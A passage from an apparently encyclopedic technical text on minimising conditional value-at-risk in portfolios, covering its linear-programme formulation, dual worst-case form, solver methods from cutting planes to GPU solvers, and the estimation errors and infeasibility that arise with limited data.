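A portfolio's loss is a weighted sum of asset returns, so it is linear in the weights and meets the condition. Portfolios that contain options meet it too, because the loss on a holding of options is proportional to the number held, even though an option's value is a curved function of the share price.

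Two further conditions are easier to break. The scenario probabilities must not depend on the weights, and Rockafellar and Uryasev called this essential for the convexity results. An investor whose own trades move prices may violate this condition. The set of allowed portfolios must also be convex. A rule that each holding be either zero or at least 5% of the portfolio breaks this, because a mix of two allowed portfolios can contain a holding of 3%.

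The proof does not work for VaR. It relies on CVaR being the minimum value of F. VaR is the threshold at which that minimum occurs, and this threshold need not be a convex function of the weights. The two independent bonds from the previous section, each with a 4% chance of losing everything, are a counterexample. Suppose an investor splits 100 between them, with a share w in the first.

| Share in the first bond | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
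|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 65.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 51.6 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 65.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 80 |

VaR is not convex here, because it is higher at the even split than with all the money in either bond. A search that lowers VaR step by step from any uneven split ends with all the money in one bond. CVaR is lowest at the even split, where VaR is 50, the highest in the table. Minimising CVaR can therefore be a poor way to minimise VaR.

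### CVaR as a worst-case average

The formula leads to a second description of CVaR, which mathematicians call its dual form. Give the N equally likely scenarios new weights q₁, …, q_N that are zero or positive, add up to one and do not exceed 1/((1−α)N). Then for every ζ,

Σ qᵢLᵢ = ζ + Σ qᵢ(Lᵢ − ζ)

≤ ζ + Σ qᵢ max(Lᵢ − ζ, 0)

≤ ζ + [1/((1−α)N)] Σ max(Lᵢ − ζ, 0) = F(w, ζ).

The first line holds because the new weights sum to one, and the last inequality holds because of the cap. The weighted average loss therefore cannot exceed F at any threshold, so it cannot exceed CVaR.

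The weighted average loss equals CVaR when the worst loss gets the full cap, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to one, with a smaller weight on the last scenario if necessary. These are the weights used to calculate CVaR with a split scenario, so CVaR is the largest weighted average loss that the cap allows. In the example at α = 0.75, the cap is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The weights are 0.4 on the loss of 12, 0.4 on the loss of 6 and the remaining 0.2 on the loss of 2, so the average is 4.8 + 2.4 + 0.4 = 7.6.

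If the scenarios have unequal probabilities pᵢ, the cap on each scenario's weight is pᵢ/(1−α), as in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025). If they are equally likely and the tail holds a whole number n of them, CVaR is the highest average loss over any n scenarios. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) derives this from the fact that the allowed weights are exactly the mixtures of equal weightings on n scenarios. For the ten losses at α = 0.80, the pair with the highest average, out of 45, is 6 and 12.

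The new weights are themselves a probability distribution, in which some scenarios are more likely than the investor assumed. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) accordingly interprets CVaR as the expectation under the worst change in probabilities that raises no outcome's probability by more than a factor of one over the tail share. With equal probabilities, the portfolio with the ten losses has an expected gain of 0.2%. If these probabilities are wrong, but none of the ten scenarios is more than four times as likely as assumed, the expected loss cannot exceed 7.6%, the CVaR at α = 0.75.

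Minimising CVaR therefore means choosing the portfolio with the lowest expected loss under its own worst-case distribution. This is a case of distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that perform well across a set of possible distributions. The worst-case distribution differs between portfolios because it puts the extra weight on each portfolio's largest losses.

Other coherent measures of risk differ only in the set of distributions they guard against. Rockafellar gives the theorem that every coherent measure, given a technical continuity condition, is the largest expected loss over some set of alternative distributions, and that each measure has exactly one such set that is closed and convex. The plain average corresponds to a set containing only the original distribution, and the worst possible loss corresponds to the set of all distributions on the same scenarios.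 The set for CVaR lies between them and grows with α. VaR has no such set, because it is not convex. (The tutorial prints the cap for CVaR as 1/α, but with α as the confidence level, which is how it defines α elsewhere, the cap is 1/(1−α).)

At α = 0.95 the set is large, since any scenario may become up to 20 times as likely as assumed. For the pension fund with 1,255 trading days, the weight of a single day can rise from 0.08% to 1.6%, and the weight of good days can fall to zero. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* also covers a milder case where each scenario must keep at least a share 1−ε of its original probability. The worst-case expected loss is then (1−ε) times the average loss plus ε times CVaR. For the ten losses, with ε = 0.5 and α = 0.75, this is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 7.6 = 3.7. An investor who minimises a mixture of average loss and CVaR therefore also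 guards against wrong probabilities, but over a smaller set of distributions than one who minimises CVaR alone.

Reweighting protects against errors in how often the listed scenarios occur, but not against the omission of an important scenario. A crash worse than any day in the record has a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by 20.

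## The linear programme for portfolio weights and how it is solved at scale

With a list of N scenarios, the function F(w, ζ) contains N terms of the form max(L_k(w) − ζ, 0), where L_k(w) is the portfolio's loss in scenario k. A linear programme cannot contain a maximum, so Rockafellar and Uryasev gave each scenario an extra variable u_k for its excess, the part of the loss above the threshold. The programme is then

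minimise ζ + (u₁ + … + u_N) / ((1−α)N)

over the weights w, the threshold ζ and the excesses u, subject to

- u_k ≥ 0 for every scenario k
- u_k ≥ L_k(w) − ζ for every scenario k
- w₁ + … + wₙ = 1, with no negative weights
- m₁w₁ + … + mₙwₙ ≥ R, where mⱼ is the expected return of asset j and R is the return target.

Under these conditions each u_k is at least the true excess. Every u_k adds to the objective, so at the minimum each one equals the true excess and the objective equals F. Minimising F over w and ζ gives the weights with the lowest CVaR, as shown in the previous section. The scenario returns appear only as fixed coefficients in L_k(w), so they can come from any distribution.

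### Two assets and five scenarios

Suppose an investor puts a fraction w of their money in shares and the rest in bonds, and considers five equally likely scenarios at α = 0.6. The tail is then the two worst scenarios, and the objective is ζ + (u₁ + … + u₅)/2. All figures are in per cent.

| Scenario | Share return | Bond return | Loss | Loss at w = 3/13 | Loss at w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
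| 1 | 10 | −3 | 3 − 13w | 0 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 7 | −1 | 1 − 8w | −0.85 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −3w | −0.69 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −5 | 1 | 6w − 1 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 5 | −10 | 3 | 13w − 3 | 0 | 3.5 |

Without a return target, the solution is w = 3/13, or 23.1% in shares, with ζ = 0. Only scenario 4 has a loss above the threshold, so u₄ = 0.385, the other excesses are zero, and CVaR is 0.385/2 = 0.192. Holding only bonds would give a CVaR of 2, and holding only shares 7.5. If w is below 3/13, the worst scenarios include scenario 1, in which bonds fall, and if w is above 3/13, they are scenarios 4 and 5, in which shares fall, and CVaR equals (19w − 4)/2.

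Shares have an expected return of 1% and bonds 0%, so the portfolio's expected return in per cent is w. A target of 0.5% requires half the money to be in shares, which raises CVaR to 2.75. Repeating this for other targets gives the efficient frontier, the lowest CVaR at each level of expected return.

| Return target | Share weight | Lowest CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.231 or less | 23.1% | 0.192 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.85 |
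| 0.5 | 50% | 2.75 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 5.125 |
| 1 | 100% | 7.5 |

On a graph of CVaR against target expected return, the frontier is flat up to 0.231 and then rises in a straight line, by 0.95 for every extra 0.1 of expected return. With more assets and scenarios, the frontier has many short straight segments and looks like a curve.

The solution of a linear programme can always be chosen at a corner of the set of allowed points, which limits how many assets the portfolio holds. At a corner, the number of assets held is at most the number of scenarios whose loss is exactly ζ, plus one if the return target binds. In the example without a target, the investor holds two assets, and scenarios 1 and 5 both have a loss of exactly zero. A portfolio of 30 assets found this way has at least 29 scenarios with a loss of exactly ζ, and its weights depend on the exact returns in those scenarios.

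### Limits on CVaR, several levels and trading costs

Some investors start from a risk limit and want the highest return it allows. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, extended the method to this problem and tested it on the shares in the S&P 100 index. The expected return becomes the objective, and the old objective becomes a condition:

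ζ + (u₁ + … + u_N) / ((1−α)N) ≤ κ

where κ is the limit on CVaR. If the limit does not bind, a solver may harmlessly return a ζ that is not VaR or excesses that are too large. In the two-asset example, κ = 2.75 leads back to half in shares and an expected return of 0.5%.

A third version combines both aims in one objective. Künzi-Bay and Mayer (2006), in *Computational aspects of minimizing conditional value-at-risk*, minimised CVaR minus the expected return, and an investor can multiply CVaR by a factor λ to reflect their risk aversion. It can be hard to select a particular portfolio by adjusting λ. The two-asset frontier is a straight segment with a slope of 9.5, so the best share weight is 23.1% for any λ above 1/9.5 = 0.105 and 100% for any λ below it. A half-and-half portfolio is optimal only when λ is exactly 1/9.5, and every other point on the segment is then equally good. A return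 target or a CVaR limit can select any point on the frontier.

Krokhmal and colleagues also set CVaR limits at several confidence levels at once, which gives the investor some control over the shape of the loss distribution. Each level adds its own N excesses, so three levels triple the number of scenario variables. Suppose the investor in the example limits CVaR to 2.75 at α = 0.6 and to 3 at α = 0.8, where the tail is the single worst scenario. The 0.8 limit binds first and caps the share weight at 6/13, or 46.2%. At that weight, CVaR at α = 0.6 is 2.38, below its limit of 2.75.

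The programme can also include trading costs. For each asset, non-negative variables bⱼ and sⱼ are the amounts bought and sold, so wⱼ = old weight + bⱼ − sⱼ. The sum of all bⱼ and sⱼ is the turnover, which the investor can cap or multiply by a cost rate and add to the loss. In the example portfolio, moving from 50% to 23.1% in shares means selling 26.9% of the portfolio and buying the same amount of bonds. If trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, this move costs 0.054% of the portfolio and lowers CVaR by 2.56. At trading costs above 4.75%, the investor would do better not to trade. Splitting each weight into a positive and a negative part in the same way allows short positions with a cap on total borrowing.

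### How many scenarios the programme needs

A solver finds the exact optimum for the scenarios it is given, but scenarios drawn from a distribution only approximate that distribution. The table shows how large the resulting error can be, using Rockafellar and Uryasev's three-asset test, described above, at α = 0.99. The exact optimum put 45.2% in the S&P 500 and had a CVaR of 15.30%. The CVaR error compares the CVaR reported by the optimiser with the exact one.

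| Scenarios | S&P 500 weight, ordinary draws | CVaR error | S&P 500 weight, Sobol sequence | CVaR error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.8% | −5.1% | 52.3% | −8.2% |
| 3,000 | 62.0% | −2.9% | 43.0% | −1.4% |
| 5,000 | 63.9% | −1.1% | 45.5% | −2.0% |
| 10,000 | 45.2% | −3.3% | 39.2% | −0.6% |
| 20,000 | 45.8% | +0.2% | 46.1% | −0.6% |

An accurate CVaR estimate does not imply accurate portfolio weights. With 5,000 ordinary draws, the CVaR estimate was off by 1.1%, but the S&P 500 weight was almost 19 percentage points too high. With 10,000 draws, the weight was correct to a tenth of a point, but the CVaR error was three times as large. At this confidence level, only 50 of 5,000 scenarios fall in the tail.

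The Sobol sequence was no better than ordinary draws with 1,000 scenarios. It was better with larger samples, and more clearly so at lower confidence levels. At α = 0.95 with 10,000 or 20,000 scenarios, its CVaR error was 0.12%, compared with about 1% for ordinary draws.

Künzi-Bay and Mayer measured the same problem by drawing ten samples of each size. They used five asset classes (Swiss, European and world shares, Swiss franc bonds and global bonds) with normal returns fitted to monthly data for 1987 to 2002, and α = 0.90. The worst of the ten optimal values differed from the exact value by 23.5% with 500 scenarios, 11.2% with 5,000, 4.1% with 10,000 and 2.8% with 20,000. These percentages look large partly because the objective, CVaR minus expected return, was only 0.59%. Even so, they concluded that solving a single sampled problem is "quite dangerous", and that more assets would probably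 need far more scenarios.

### Why the programme grows with the number of scenarios

The programme has n + 1 + N variables and N + 2 constraints, not counting the sign conditions. For the pension fund with eight exchange-traded funds and 1,255 trading days, that is 1,264 variables and 1,257 constraints, which is easy to solve. Each extra asset adds one variable, while each extra scenario adds a variable, a constraint and a row of n returns. Almost none of these returns are zero, so solvers cannot use their shortcuts for tables that are mostly zeros.

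General-purpose solvers mostly use one of two methods. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the allowed set, and needs more moves as the number of scenarios grows. Rockafellar and Uryasev's programmes took up to 8,704 iterations at 20,000 scenarios, and at most a minute and a half on a 300 MHz computer. Interior-point methods move through the inside of the set and take far fewer steps, but must solve a large system of linear equations at each one. Eliminating the weights from that system first leaves a dense N × N table, which has 400 million entries for 20,000 scenarios, while eliminating the excesses first leaves a table of roughly n × n. A general solver's performance therefore depends on whether it detects this structure.

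Computers were fast enough for moderate problems even two decades ago. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* reports that a 700 MHz PC could optimise a portfolio of 1,000 instruments over 20,000 scenarios. The specialised methods matter for much larger scenario sets and for investors who solve similar problems hundreds of times, for instance to trace a frontier or test a strategy on past data.

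### Solving the dual programme

Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value. For the CVaR programme its main variables are the worst-case scenario weights q₁, …, q_N from the previous section. With y_kj as the return of asset j in scenario k, the dual is

maximise v + ηR

subject to

- q₁ + … + q_N = 1
- 0 ≤ q_k ≤ 1/((1−α)N) for every scenario k
- v ≤ −(q₁y_1j + … + q_N y_Nj) − ηmⱼ for every asset j, with η ≥ 0.

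The dual has n + 1 constraints besides the bounds on individual variables, which simplex solvers handle separately with little extra computation. The simplex method works with a square matrix that has one row per constraint, so for 397 shares and 20,000 scenarios the dual reduces that matrix from 20,002 rows to 398.

The dual solution also proves that a portfolio is optimal. In the two-asset example without a target, the best q is 0.365, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.135. With these probabilities, shares and bonds both lose 0.192 on average, and so does any mixture of them. No q_k exceeds the cap of 0.5, so no portfolio can have a CVaR below 0.192. With the target of 0.5%, η is 9.5, which is the slope of the frontier, so the investor can estimate how much a slightly higher target would raise CVaR without solving the problem again.

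In Künzi-Bay and Mayer's tests with 20,000 scenarios, the dual simplex method in the commercial solver CPLEX took 55 seconds, while the ordinary simplex method in IBM's OSL took 273 seconds. Part of that gap is due to the different software.

### Cutting planes

Künzi-Bay and Mayer replaced the N excesses with one variable e, the average excess over all scenarios, and minimised ζ + e/(1−α). For e to be at least the true average excess, it must satisfy

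(1/N) × (sum of L_k(w) − ζ over the scenarios in K) ≤ e

for every group K of scenarios. With 100 scenarios there are 2¹⁰⁰ such groups, far too many to list, but only a few matter at the optimum. The algorithm therefore starts with one condition and adds others as it needs them:

1. Solve the small programme with the conditions collected so far. It has too few conditions, so its value is a lower bound on the true minimum.
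2. Calculate every scenario's loss for the resulting weights, and collect the scenarios with losses above ζ. This group gives the true average excess, and hence F, which is an upper bound.
3. Stop if the bounds agree. Otherwise add the condition for this group, called a cut, and return to step 1.

The two-asset example takes three rounds:

| Round | Group in the newest condition | Share weight | Lower bound | Upper bound |
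|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five scenarios | 100% | −1 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 4 and 5 | 19.0% | −0.190 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 23.1% | 0.192 | 0.192 |

The condition in round 1 contains only the average loss, so the investor buys only shares. Later conditions add first the scenarios where shares fall, then the one where bonds fall. In round 3 several thresholds fit the conditions equally well, and if the solver returns one other than ζ = 0, the algorithm needs one or two more cuts to close the gap.

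Künzi-Bay and Mayer's program, CVaRMin, needed 25 to 49 cuts for the five asset classes. The table gives its times in seconds on a PC with 1 GB of memory, next to those of general-purpose solvers.

| Scenarios | CVaRMin | BPMPD, interior point | CPLEX, interior point | CPLEX, dual simplex | OSL, simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 2.52 | 17.88 |
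| 10,000 | 0.08 | 1.17 | 5.86 | 12.31 | 74.59 |
| 20,000 | 0.19 | 2.42 | 30.33 | 55.23 | 273.13 |

When the number of scenarios increased from 5,000 to 20,000, CVaRMin took about four times as long, in proportion to the number of scenarios, while both CPLEX methods took more than 20 times as long. On ten random problems with 50 variables and 20,000 scenarios, CVaRMin took between 0.5 and 2.3 seconds and the fastest general solver took at least 14. CVaRMin's optimal values agreed with OSL's to about one part in a billion, so its speed did not come from stopping early. General solvers have improved a great deal since 2006, so the ratios would be different today.

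Reusing cuts can also speed up the solution of a series of similar problems. Künzi-Bay and Mayer solved the portfolio problem at 100 confidence levels from 0.6 to 0.999. Starting each level with the binding cuts from the previous one reduced the total time from 20.5 to 16.3 seconds. The same idea works for a CVaR limit, which is the main case in Hofmann's *Accelerated Portfolio Optimization with Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraints using a Cutting-Plane Method* (2014).

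### Subgradient methods and smoothing

An optimiser can also work on F directly, without any excess variables. Because F has kinks, these methods use a subgradient, which at a kink is any slope between those on the two sides. Away from the kinks the slopes of F are

- for the weight of asset j: −(sum of y_kj over the scenarios with loss above ζ) / ((1−α)N)
- for the threshold: 1 − (number of those scenarios) / ((1−α)N).

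Each step requires one pass through the table of returns, and the problem keeps n + 1 variables however many scenarios there are. The method has trouble near the optimum because the slope may not shrink as the search approaches it. In the two-asset example, the slope of F in w at ζ = 0 is 9.5 just above the best share weight of 0.231, and at least 3.5 in size just below it. With steps of 0.02 times the slope, the share weight moves from 0.5 to 0.31, then to 0.12 and 0.33, and keeps jumping across 0.231. Steadily shortening the steps fixes this but slows progress. In the worst case, ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many steps.

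For the Nikkei options hedge, Rockafellar and Uryasev used a refined subgradient method that adapts its steps to the slopes it has already computed. Adjusting the positions in four options over 1,000 scenarios took 400 to 800 iterations to reach six correct digits, which was four to eight minutes in the slow Mathematica version of their code. They expected linear programming to do better for hedges with more than about 1,000 instruments.

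One way to smooth out the kinks is to replace max(x, 0) with (x + δ)²/(4δ) when x lies between −δ and δ, and keep it unchanged elsewhere. The two functions differ by at most δ/4, so the smoothed F exceeds the true one by at most δ/(4(1−α)), which is 5δ at α = 0.95. At that α, a δ of at most 0.002 percentage points keeps the error in CVaR within 0.01 percentage points. A smaller δ makes the bend sharper, so an ordinary gradient method must take shorter steps. *Superquantiles at Work* smooths the dual form of CVaR instead.

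Second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the problem, get close to a precise answer in fewer steps. Roth and Cui (2024), in *Fast Computation of Superquantile-Constrained Optimization Through Implicit Scenario Reduction*, argue that the tail makes these methods easier to apply, even though every scenario must be ranked. Scenarios well below the threshold have no effect on the slopes, so the heaviest computation in each step can leave most of them out.

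### Operator splitting

Operator splitting divides a problem into parts that are each easy to solve, and alternates between them until they agree. Luxenberg, Pérez-Piñeiro and colleagues (2025), in *An Operator Splitting Method for Large-Scale CVaR-Constrained Quadratic Programs*, applied it to problems with a CVaR limit and an objective that may include variance. Their method keeps a list z of N numbers next to the portfolio's actual losses, and repeats four steps:

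1. Find the weights that best balance the objective against matching the losses to z. This means solving a system of n linear equations whose matrix rarely changes, so the solver does most of the work once.
2. Replace z with the nearest list whose CVaR is within the limit.
3. Move any weights or sums of weights that break their own limits back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Add the remaining mismatch to a running correction, which pulls the two sides together in the next round.

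The second step is the difficult one. Take the ten losses from the first section, with worst values 12, 6 and 2, and suppose the limit on CVaR at α = 0.80 is 4. The two largest losses must then add up to 8 instead of 18. The method lowers both by the same amount until the smaller one equals the third, which gives 8, 2 and 2. Lowering only the 8 and one of the 2s from there would leave the other 2 as one of the two largest losses. The method therefore lowers the tied losses together, and the largest twice as fast, until the three are 6.67, 1.33 and 1.33 and the two largest add up to 8. The other seven losses don't change. Sorting is the slowest part, and the whole step took half a millisecond for 10,000 scenarios and two seconds for ten million.

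Luxenberg and colleagues compared their solver with Mosek, a commercial solver, and Clarabel, an open-source one, on problems with 2,000 assets and α = 0.95. They drew the returns from a mixture of calm markets and stressed ones with twice the volatility. Each attempt ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and had a two-hour limit. Clarabel failed to finish on problems with 100,000 or more scenarios, and Mosek on those with one million or more. Their solver handled one million scenarios in under 26 minutes, and on smaller problems it was between ten and a thousand times as fast.

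Part of the new method's advantage comes from lower accuracy. It stopped at a relative tolerance of 0.001, while Mosek and Clarabel ran with their much tighter defaults. At a tolerance of one in a million, its objective values matched theirs to about four significant figures. The loss of precision rarely matters for portfolios because it is small compared with the sampling errors above. The method also rounds the number of scenarios in the tail up to a whole number, so for the pension fund it would average 63 days instead of 62.75.

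### Solvers for graphics processors

Since 2025, graphics processors (GPUs) have made it practical to solve the original linear programme directly at large scale. GPUs multiply large matrices very quickly but are poorly suited to the matrix factorisations in simplex and interior-point methods. PDLP, the method behind most of the new solvers, needs only multiplications. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes how PDLP improves the solutions of a programme and its dual together.

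One step of PDLP on the CVaR programme works roughly as follows. The solver multiplies the table of returns by the current portfolio weights to get the loss in each scenario. It raises q_k where the loss exceeds ζ + u_k and lowers it where the loss is smaller. It then multiplies the table by the new q to get each asset's average loss under those probabilities, and moves money out of the assets that do worst. It raises the threshold ζ if the q_k add up to more than one and lowers it if they add up to less. Each step takes little computation, but the method needs many steps, and researchers long doubted that such methods could give accurate solutions.

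NVIDIA's *量化投资组合优化助力实时财务决策提速*, published in English in December 2025 as *Accelerating Real-Time Financial Decisions with Quantitative Portfolio Optimization*, gives timings for a CVaR programme with 397 shares from the S&P 500 and 20,000 scenarios simulated from a distribution fitted to past daily returns. The programme allows short selling and limits each weight, cash and total exposure. It has 20,796 variables, the same number of constraints and about eight million non-zero coefficients.

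NVIDIA solved the linear programme on data from seven market periods between 2005 and 2024. Its cuOpt solver took between 0.45 and 0.92 seconds on an H200 GPU. An open-source solver on an Intel server processor took between 42 and 76 seconds at the same tolerance of one in ten thousand, so the GPU was 46 to 167 times as fast. NVIDIA sells the hardware and did not name the competing solver, and the comparison leaves out cutting-plane methods and operator splitting. In the example run, setting up the problem took 0.49 seconds and solving it took 0.37, so a faster solver would save at most 0.37 seconds at this size.

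GPU solvers have continued to improve. *cuPDLPx* (2025) is an open-source version for a single GPU, and *D-PDLP* (2026) spreads the method over several. Most recently, *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (Baicev, Park and colleagues, 2026) runs several variants of the algorithm on one problem at the same time and stops when the first finishes, because no single variant is best on every problem. This made it up to five times as fast as one variant alone. On one standard set of linear programmes it beat the other GPU solvers of its type, and on another it matched cuPDLPx.

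Baicev and colleagues also solved thousands of portfolio problems for a backtest, cutting the total time by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with interior-point solvers. Those problems penalise variance, so the result does not carry over directly to CVaR. The saving comes partly from solving many problems in one batch, which works only if they share the same coefficients and differ in their limits or objective. The points on a CVaR frontier can be batched because only the return target changes, but successive days in a CVaR backtest cannot, because new scenarios change the returns in the constraints.

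### Minimising VaR instead

None of these methods can minimise VaR, which depends on which scenarios the investor chooses to ignore. The usual formulation gives each scenario a variable b_k that must be either 0 or 1:

minimise ζ

subject to L_k(w) ≤ ζ + M b_k for every k, and b₁ + … + b_N ≤ (1−α)N

where M is a number larger than any possible loss. Setting b_k to 1 switches off the condition for scenario k. For the pension fund at α = 0.95, the solver must choose which 62 of 1,255 days to ignore, and there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to do so. Solvers for such integer programmes rule out most combinations without trying them, but in the worst case the time still grows exponentially with N.

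The two-asset example shows what a search has to deal with even when there are only five scenarios.

| Share weight | 60% VaR | 60% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 11.1% | −0.33 | 0.83 |
| 14.3% | −0.14 | 0.50 |
| 19.0% | −0.52 | 0.33 |
| 23.1% | 0 | 0.19 |
| 100% | −3 | 7.5 |

VaR has local minima at 11.1% and 19.0% in shares, and its lowest value is at 100%, where the two bad scenarios produce losses of 5 and 10. Künzi-Bay and Mayer point to algorithms that look for a low-VaR portfolio by solving a series of CVaR programmes, so a faster CVaR solver speeds up these algorithms too.

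## How reliable CVaR-optimal portfolios are

A year of daily returns contains about 250 observations. At α = 0.95 the tail holds 12.5 of them, and at α = 0.975 it holds 6.25. A longer record adds observations, but markets change. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (El Karoui, Lim and Vahn, 2011) cites evidence that even fortnightly or monthly returns keep a stable distribution for no more than about five years. Five years of monthly returns put only three observations in a 5% tail.

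For a portfolio with fixed weights, these numbers are only a minor problem. El Karoui and colleagues give a large-sample formula for the variance of an estimated CVaR. For normal returns with mean zero and 250 days of data, it implies a standard error of 7.6% of the true CVaR at α = 0.95 and 8.7% at α = 0.975. An estimated standard deviation has a standard error of 4.5% of its true value.

Optimisation makes the error worse, because the optimiser picks weights that make those 12 or 13 losses small, and they may be small because of luck in the sample rather than because the portfolio is safe. Suppose ten funds all have a true CVaR of 2%, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.16%. The lowest of the ten estimates is 1.75% on average, so an investor who picks that fund expects a CVaR of about 1.75% when the true value is 2%. A portfolio optimiser chooses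 among infinitely many mixtures, so it has more chances to find one whose estimate is low by luck.

The bias always goes in the same direction:

E[lowest sample CVaR] ≤ lowest E[sample CVaR] ≤ lowest true CVaR ≤ true CVaR of the chosen portfolio

The first inequality holds because, in every sample, the optimised portfolio's sample CVaR is at most that of any fixed portfolio. The second applies the same argument to the threshold ζ, since the sample CVaR is a minimum over ζ. This minimisation also biases the CVaR of a minibatch in training. The third holds because no portfolio has a lower true CVaR than the true optimum. On average, then, the investor takes more risk than necessary and sees too low an estimate of that risk.

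### Coherent but fragile

Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn measured both effects by simulation in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (2009), whose journal version is *Conditional value‐at‐risk in portfolio optimization: Coherent but fragile* (2011). They fitted a normal distribution to 299 monthly returns of five US share indices from 1984 to 2009. They also built two models with crashes, in which all five indices fall together in 5% of months. The size of the fall follows an exponential distribution in one model and a power law, which has a much fatter tail, in the other.

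They drew 50 artificial histories of 50, 200 or 400 months from each model. They optimised on each history at α = 0.99, allowing short selling, and calculated the chosen portfolio's CVaR under the model that produced the data. The table gives the lowest and highest CVaR over the 50 histories, in per cent a month, for portfolios without a return target.

| Model | Months | Minimum variance, true CVaR | Minimum CVaR, true CVaR | Minimum CVaR, as the investor sees it |
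|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 4.65–5.60 | 4.65–7.23 | 1.65–3.80 |
| Normal | 400 | 4.63–4.72 | 4.64–5.62 | 3.77–4.97 |
| Exponential crashes | 50 | 22.98–23.91 | 22.04–111.20 | 1.88–47.06 |
| Exponential crashes | 400 | 23.39–23.76 | 21.94–28.76 | 12.40–34.39 |
| Power-law crashes | 50 | 9.90–21.51 | 10.43–27.58 | 2.55–6.87 |
| Power-law crashes | 400 | 9.80–15.80 | 9.88–11.77 | 5.55–9.46 |

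With 50 months of normally distributed returns, the 50 investors' estimated CVaRs were at most 3.80%, while their portfolios' true CVaRs were at least 4.65%. In the exponential model, one portfolio had a CVaR above 100%, which is possible because short positions can lose more than the investor's capital.

Lim and colleagues then set a return target of 0.4% a month and gave the investor the true expected returns. With normally distributed returns, the lowest possible CVaR at this target is about 6.1%. Portfolios chosen from 50 months of data to minimise CVaR had true CVaRs of 6.2% to 9.4%, up to 54% above the optimum, while those chosen to minimise variance came within 13% of it. When the investor also had to estimate the expected returns, both methods did badly, with true CVaRs from under 5% to about 22%, and errors in those estimates mattered more than the choice of risk measure.

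The design puts CVaR at a disadvantage because, at α = 0.99, the tail of a 50-month history holds half a month, so the optimiser was minimising the single worst month. Normal returns also favour minimising variance, which has the same optimal portfolio as minimising CVaR but uses every observation. Under the power-law model, however, with 200 months (almost 17 years) of data or more, minimising CVaR gave a narrower range of true CVaRs than minimising variance, and a much lower worst case.

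El Karoui and colleagues ran a milder test with ten stocks, 250 days of normally distributed returns and α = 0.95, again with estimated expected returns. For an expected return of 0.1% a day, the true daily CVaR of the optimised portfolios ranged from 1.3% to 4%.

### When the programme has no solution

With too little data and no limit on short selling, the linear programme may have no optimal solution. Suppose fund A returns 2%, −1% and 3% in three months and fund B returns 1%, −2% and 1%. A beats B by at least one percentage point every month. An investor can hold A, sell B short for ten times their capital and put the proceeds into A. The returns are then 12%, 9% and 23%, so the worst month in the sample is a gain of 9%. Shorting twenty times their capital raises the worst month to a gain of 19%, and CVaR falls without limit as the short position grows. A's advantage over B may be due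 to chance and may disappear the next month.

This failure affects every coherent risk measure, as *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (2008) discusses. The position D, which is long A and short B, gains at least 1 in every scenario, so monotonicity and translation invariance give ρ(D) ≤ −1. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity then give ρ(A + kD) ≤ ρ(A) − k, which has no lower limit as k grows. Variance cannot fall below zero, so minimising it breaks down only when there are no more observations than assets.

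For CVaR with α below 1, the failure occurs whenever the position D makes an average gain over its worst (1−α) share of months, even if A does not beat B in every month. A lower α therefore makes the failure more likely, even though the CVaR estimate uses more of the data.

Ciliberti, Kondor and Mézard, in *On the Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, calculated when the programme breaks down for independent normal returns. When the numbers of assets and observations are both large, there is almost never a finite solution if the ratio of assets to observations is above a critical value. This value is close to 0.5 for α of 0.9 or more, and 0.4945 at α = 0.8. It falls to zero as α does, because at α = 0 CVaR is just the average loss, and any difference in average returns leaves the programme without a finite solution. At the usual confidence levels, an investor with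 250 days of data will therefore almost never get a finite solution for 125 or more shares.

In smaller problems the boundary is blurred. For the single worst loss, the chance that some combination of n assets never loses in T periods is

[C(T−1, 0) + C(T−1, 1) + … + C(T−1, n−2)] / 2^(T−1)

where C counts combinations, and the return distribution is symmetric with equal means. With ten assets this is 32% for 20 periods and about one in 6,800 for 40.

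Below the critical ratio, a solution exists but may be poor. According to *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall* (2014), the error grows as the inverse square root of the distance to the critical line, so near the line, cutting the distance to a quarter doubles the error. The optimiser's estimate of CVaR falls to zero at the same line, where the portfolio's true risk is greatest.

### How much data is enough

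Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, calculated how many observations per asset keep the error below a given level. The error is the percentage by which the chosen portfolio's true CVaR exceeds the lowest possible CVaR. The last column is for an investor who knows that returns are normal and estimates only their means and covariances.

| Error | α = 0.90 | α = 0.95 | α = 0.975 | α = 0.975, fitted normal |
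|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 47 | 72 | 13 |
| 10% | 17 | 24 | 35 | 7 |
| 20% | 9 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

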